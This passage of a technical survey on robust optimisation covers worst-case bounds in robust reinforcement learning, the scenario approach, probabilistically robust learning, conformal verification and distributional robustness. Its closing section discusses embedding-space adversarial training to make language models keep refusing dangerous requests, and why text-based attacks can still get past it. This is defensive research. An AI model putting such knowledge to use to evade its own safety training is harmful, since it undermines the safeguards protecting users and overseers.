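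Andam and colleagues maximise the ordinary reward subject to a lower limit on the reward under the worst observations, and raise the multiplier on this constraint when the policy falls short. Because the worst-case reward is hard to compute, they replace it with bounds. One bound says that the loss of reward is at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average change in the policy's action probabilities under attack, where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The bound therefore gives no information unless the average change is below 0.005. It may be a useful training signal, but it is far too loose to certify most policies.

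### Time-correlated attacks

Real sensor errors often persist or grow, like the drift of a positioning signal. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks that can change the perturbation by only a limited amount at each step, with a limit that grows as the attack continues. If the errors must also stay within the same box as before, this restriction cannot make the adversary stronger. A true upper bound for independent errors would therefore also hold for correlated ones.

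TCRL trains a second network to estimate the worst-case cost through the dynamic programming equation and applies the safety limit to that estimate. It also discourages rewards that are correlated over time, to make them harder for an attacker to predict. The estimate is not a certificate, because a trained network solves the equation only approximately. (The printed training target also takes the lowest cost over the possible actions, where the definition takes the highest. If the code does the same, the network estimates a best case.)

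Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car must circle a hazard or run between safety boundaries. They averaged each result over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds. Their main adversary, which they call worst-case, makes time-correlated changes to the observations to raise the cost and lower the reward. Their simpler Max-Cost attack picks the observation with the highest expected cost at each step. The table compares the average safety costs of TCRL and a baseline trained against the Max-Cost attack.

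| Task | TCRL, time-correlated attack | TCRL, Max-Cost attack | Baseline, time-correlated attack | Baseline, Max-Cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 3.84 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 8.58 |
| Ball-Run | 1.56 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 4.58 |
| Car-Circle | 2.38 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Car-Run | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Under the time-correlated attack, TCRL had the lowest cost in all four tasks, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than the baselines. But TCRL's cost was three to four times as high under the simpler attack in every task, so the time-correlated attack was not the worst case for this policy. TCRL also earned more reward under the time-correlated attack than with no attack (900 versus 760 in Car-Run, for example). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's caution in normal conditions. The attack was supposed to lower the reward, so a simpler explanation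 is that it was weak against TCRL.

A fairer comparison uses the highest cost that any of the tested attacks caused. By this measure, TCRL does better than the baseline in the two ball tasks (15.56 against 25.32, and 6.62 against 29.32) and worse in the two car tasks (7.58 against 5.38, and 0.72 against 0.44). The baseline's 5.38 comes from a third attack, which tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible. All of these figures are lower bounds on the worst-case cost.

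## Weaker requirements that make the worst case easier to handle

The methods so far require a constraint to hold for every perturbation in U. A modeller can also weaken this requirement enough to compute or check it. Doing so always gives up part of the guarantee, and which part depends on how the requirement is weakened.

### Sampling the constraints

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced, draws N perturbations at random from a probability distribution over U and solves the ordinary optimisation problem with the constraint imposed only for those N perturbations. The solution may violate the constraint elsewhere in U, so the theory bounds its violation probability, which is the probability that g(x,u) > 0 for a new u drawn from the same distribution.

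Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the guarantee for problems that are convex in x. Let d be the number of decision variables. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then the violation probability is at most ε, except with probability β that the sample was unlucky. With 10 variables, ε = 1% and β one in a million, 4,764 samples are enough. Lowering β to one in ten billion adds only 1,842 more. The formula simplifies a sharper condition, which is exact for some problems and needs only about 3,260 samples here.

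A few thousand constraints can stand in for infinitely many because at most d of them determine the solution of a convex problem. The solver could drop the rest without changing its answer. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, build their proof on this count. Pick any d of the N samples and solve the problem with those alone. If the resulting decision has a violation probability above ε, it satisfies all the other samples with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d). There are (N choose d) ways to pick the d samples, so the method returns a bad decision with probability at most

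(N choose d) × (1 − ε)^(N−d).

In the example, this falls below one in a million at about 8,900 samples. An earlier bound, d/(εβ), would have required a billion.

The guarantee assumes nothing about how g depends on u, which is where most robust counterparts fail. But it relies on convexity in x, and a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the approach to non-convex problems by assessing the solution after it is found, based on how many samples it depends on. If a trained network depends on nearly all its samples, this assessment guarantees almost nothing.

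Calafiore and Campi tested their method on a controller with six design variables, for a system with two uncertain parameters. They designed the controller using 5,170 samples, enough for ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, and then tested it on six million new ones. It violated the constraints on about 69 of these, which gives an estimated violation probability of 0.00115%, about 870 times lower than the 1% allowed. Because some violations remained, the controller was not robust feasible.

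### How bad the unsampled perturbations can be

Suppose a decision fails only in one corner of a k-dimensional cube, in a region spanning a tenth of each side. A random draw hits this region with probability 0.1ᵏ. With two uncertain numbers, 4,764 draws would hit it about 48 times. With ten, the probability is one in ten billion, and all 4,764 draws would miss it with probability 99.99995%. The guarantee limits how often the constraint fails, but g could take any value in that corner.

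Sampling can miss the worst case even in one dimension, as it did when a learner set θ to the smallest x in its sample. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) uses a similar example to show that the sampled solution may never be robust feasible, however large N is. In that example the violation shrinks as N grows, but in high-dimensional problems it may stay large.

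The size of the violation does have a bound if g changes by at most K per unit of ℓ∞ distance in u. If the inner maximum exceeds Kr, then g is positive at every perturbation within distance r of the worst one. In a cube with sides of length 1, those perturbations fill at least a share rᵏ of the volume. A violation probability of at most ε under uniform sampling therefore implies

φ(x) ≤ K × ε^(1/k).

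At ε = 1%, the bound is 0.1K for two uncertain numbers and 0.63K for ten. A bound of 0.63K is nearly useless, since g cannot vary by more than K across the whole cube. Reducing it to 0.1K with ten uncertain numbers requires an ε of one in ten billion, which takes about 476 billion samples by the formula above. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove a general version of this bound and regard the exponential growth as inherent in the approach.

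Ben-Tal and colleagues also object that the number of samples, N, can become large in high dimensions. Even without a bound on the worst case, N grows in proportion to d, so a convex model with a million parameters would need about 200 million samples at ε = 1%.

In favourable cases, adding a safety margin to sampled constraints can ensure that a decision satisfies all the constraints, including those not sampled. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with a decision that must stay inside a circle, where each perturbation gives one tangent line as a constraint. If the circle has radius 1, five evenly spaced tangents form a pentagon whose corners lie 1.236 from the centre, and a decision at a corner violates 20% of all the tangent constraints. If the modeller moves each line inwards to a distance of 0.809 from the centre,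 the whole pentagon fits inside the circle, so every decision in it satisfies all the constraints. This also excludes some good decisions between the pentagon and the circle. The margin has to match the largest gap between samples, which is easy to see on a circle but not in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Requiring the constraint for most perturbations

Sampling leaves a small failure probability as a by-product, whereas Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, include one in the formulation of the problem. They choose a distribution over the perturbations δ of each input and a tolerance α, then replace the maximum loss over δ with the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. This is a chance constraint on the perturbations around each data point.

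That value is awkward to minimise, so they use an upper bound on it from finance, the conditional value at risk. It is the average loss over the worst share α of perturbations, and it equals

the minimum over t of t + (1/α) × E[max(0, ℓ(δ) − t)].

This is convex in t for any network. The training method draws random perturbations of each image rather than searching for a worst-case one, adjusts t with a few gradient steps, and then changes θ to lower the losses that exceed t.

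Two losses from the discussion of DALE show how much this can leave out. With α at 10%, if δ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is δ itself, the threshold is 0.9 and the average loss above it is 0.95, both close to the maximum of 1. If δ instead consists of ten such numbers and the loss is the smallest of them, the maximum is still 1, but the threshold is 0.21 and the average loss above it is 0.28.

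Robey and colleagues study a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed inputs. They prove that, for every α above zero, the accuracy lost by protecting against a share 1 − α of the perturbations in an ℓ₂ ball vanishes as the number of input variables grows. The loss from protecting against all the perturbations does not vanish.

This happens because the protection shrinks too. Random changes to many inputs nearly cancel in a linear score. With 3,072 inputs, 99% of the perturbations in a ball move the score by less than 4.2% as much as the worst one does. Protecting against 99% of the ball is therefore equivalent to protecting against every perturbation in a ball about 4% as wide.

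Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same thing in a deep network. The perturbations change each colour value by up to 8/255, and the last column gives the share of images that the network labels correctly for at least 99% of uniformly random perturbations.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack | Right for 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
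| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method leads the last column by 5.65 points. The paper gives the lead as more than six points, which is true against PGD training but not against DALE. The method's accuracy on unaltered images is almost the same as that of ordinary training, but under attack it classifies fewer than one image in a hundred correctly. Nearly nine in ten images pass the probabilistic test, so most of the images that pass must have a harmful perturbation that an ordinary attack finds.

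Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, since the harmful perturbations fill only a small volume. That is a good reason to relax the requirement if the perturbations are random, as with sensor noise, but not if an adversary can use gradients to find the harmful ones.

Worst-case (adversarial) training often helps against random perturbations too. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models, seven data sets and ten architectures. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to both worst-case and random perturbations more than methods designed for random ones, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods did not help in the same way against worst-case perturbations, but they kept higher accuracy on unaltered images, and their robustness carried over better from training data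 to new data.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where the probabilistic method scores best on its own test. Part of the difference may be that the adversarially trained network starts with lower accuracy. It is less sensitive to noise, though: from the first column to the last, accuracy falls by about 2 points with PGD training and by 5 with the probabilistic method.

### Estimating the probability of failure

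A tester may also want the failure probability of a finished network. If it is one in a billion, plain random sampling needs billions of evaluations to see a single failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break the rare event into a series of common ones:

1. Draw many random perturbations and evaluate the constraint function at each.
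2. Keep the highest tenth, say, and record the lowest value among them as the new level.
3. Copy the survivors to restore the original number, and move each copy by a random walk that never drops below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where violations begin, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth of the samples survive each round, nine rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. Any violation the method finds is a genuine counterexample. If the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and reports a probability of zero.

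That zero is only a statistical estimate, so violations may still exist. The walkers collect where the constraint function is already high, so they can miss a narrow violating region surrounded by low values, much as an attack can stop at a local maximum below the global one.

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk, and that full verification is neither necessary nor realistic for them. Whether some risk is acceptable depends on who chooses the perturbation. The argument against full verification was stronger in 2018 than it is now, given the 2026 competition results on VGG-16, although Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

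### Conformal verification

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any network, whatever its shape. A tester draws random perturbations, computes the constraint's value at each, and sorts the values. With 999 values and a tolerance of 1%, the tester takes the 990th smallest as the bound.

A fresh perturbation from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the bound only if it lands in one of the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. If the bound is zero or less, the constraint holds for a fresh perturbation with probability at least 99%, regardless of the number of inputs and parameters.

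O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that this is the scenario approach in disguise. Finding the bound means minimising a single variable t subject to g(x,uᵢ) ≤ t for every sample except the r largest, which the tester discards. For such problems, the expected violation probability is at most

(r + d)/(m + 1).

With d = 1, r = 9 and m = 999, this is again 1%.

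The figure is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can give a worse bound. To limit the chance of exceeding ε = 1% to one in a million, a designer can take the largest of 1,375 sampled values. Discarding the top nine raises the number needed to about 3,260, the same as for ten variables with no discards, because each discarded sample counts as an extra variable in the theory. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the link to general design methods that discard samples. It describes the gain as mainly interpretive, since classical scenario theory already gives guarantees at least as strong.

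The meaning of the result depends on what the tester samples. If the tester samples random perturbations of one image, the result covers only random noise on that image. A tester could instead sample random images and compute a certificate for each, as an upper bound on its inner maximum. The conformal bound then covers the worst perturbation of a new image with probability 99%, where the probability is over the selection of images. However, this brings back the work of computing certificates. Using an attack's result instead would be faster, but the guarantee would then cover only that attack.

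### Charging for the size of a perturbation

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, keep the adversary but change the rules. In place of a hard cap on the norm, the adversary may choose any δ and pays for its size. For one data point with loss ℓ(δ), the penalised maximum is

ψ = the maximum over δ of ℓ(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂²,

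where γ is the price.

Suppose the gradient of ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then ℓ curves upwards at a rate of at most L in any direction, and subtracting the penalty reduces that curvature by γ. If γ exceeds L, the penalised loss is strongly concave, so gradient ascent quickly finds its maximum even though ℓ may have many peaks. Training then proceeds like adversarial training and converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

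A high price also keeps the adversary close to home. At the maximum, the slope of the loss equals γ‖δ‖. That slope is at most G + L‖δ‖, where G is the slope at the unaltered input, so

‖δ‖ ≤ G/(γ − L).

If training has flattened the loss around a data point, G is small and the adversary hardly moves.

Take ℓ(δ) = 1 − cos δ, which is 0 at δ = 0 and rises to 2 at δ = π. Here L = 1. Any penalty weight above 1 makes the problem easy to solve, but the penalised maximum is then 0, at δ = 0, and the peak at π has no effect on the result. With a weight of 0.1, the penalised maximum is about 1.55, at δ ≈ ±2.85, but the function now has several local maxima and gradient ascent can stop at a bad one.

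The penalised maximum still gives a valid certificate. For any δ of length at most R, the definition of ψ implies that

ℓ(δ) ≤ ψ + γR²/2.

This is the Lagrangian relaxation from the theory of counterparts, with a fixed multiplier. In the cosine example with γ = 1, the bound is 0.005 at R = 0.1, almost exactly the true maximum. At R = π, the bound is 4.93, although the loss never exceeds 2.

The second case is more typical for images. Covering changes of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image requires a radius of 1.74. If L were 10, the added term at that radius would be at least 15, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a standard classification loss of 2.3.

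Sinha and colleagues express the guarantee as a distributionally robust requirement. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving one into the other, here with a cost of ½‖δ‖₂² for each move. Over all distributions within distance r of the data distribution, the worst expected loss equals the minimum over γ of γr plus the average penalised maximum. Because r limits only the average cost of the moves, an adversary with r = 0.005 could move every data point by 0.1, or move 1% of them by 1. The requirement therefore covers some perturbations that a cap of 0.1 on each point would exclude.

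The guarantee covers only "small to moderate" robustness. The method also needs smooth units, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so no finite L exists. Even with smooth units, L is hard to know. The paper suggests checking the curvature at each training point, but the certificate relies on concavity at every point the adversary might choose.

### Continuous changes in place of text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An adversary who may choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ options. Projected gradient ascent does not apply directly because these options are discrete, with no small steps between them.

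Inside the model, however, each token becomes a vector of numbers called its embedding, which later layers transform into other vectors. A trainer can let the adversary add any δ of norm at most ε to these vectors and then use ordinary gradient steps. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of normal training, while a search over text may need thousands of evaluations for a single example.

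Robustness to δ implies robustness to text if the continuous set covers the discrete one. Replacing one token with another amounts to adding the difference between their embeddings, so the ball covers that replacement exactly when the difference has norm at most ε. If the ball covers every replacement the adversary can make, an upper bound over the ball is also an upper bound over the text. Robustness throughout the ball implies nothing about replacements outside it.

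A constraint that covers every possible token substitution can be too strict. Suppose a model must refuse a dangerous request under every perturbation within a distance ε of its token embeddings. If ε is large enough to reach every token, the allowed perturbations also include the embeddings of harmless requests of the same length, which the model should answer. No useful model satisfies that constraint, so the trainer has to choose a smaller ε, which leaves some substitutions uncovered.

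Token replacements that each fit inside a ball can also fall outside it when combined. If 20 replacements each move a different embedding by 1, the whole change has ℓ₂ norm √20 ≈ 4.47. A δ of fixed dimension cannot represent inserted tokens, because they change the length of the sequence.

Perturbing a later layer may help cover rewordings, since two phrasings with the same meaning can have very different tokens but similar internal vectors. But it makes coverage harder to check, because no one has a usable description of all the vectors that text can produce at that layer.

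Coverage therefore mostly has to be tested empirically. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues reported in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that training on perturbed embeddings made five language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, substantially more resistant to several text-based attacks while preserving their usefulness. Robustness can carry over to perturbations outside the set used in training. But the evidence consists of attacks that failed. A stronger search over text could still find a violation, either because it lies outside the ball or because training, which used gradient ascent on a non-concave function, never found the worst point inside the ball.
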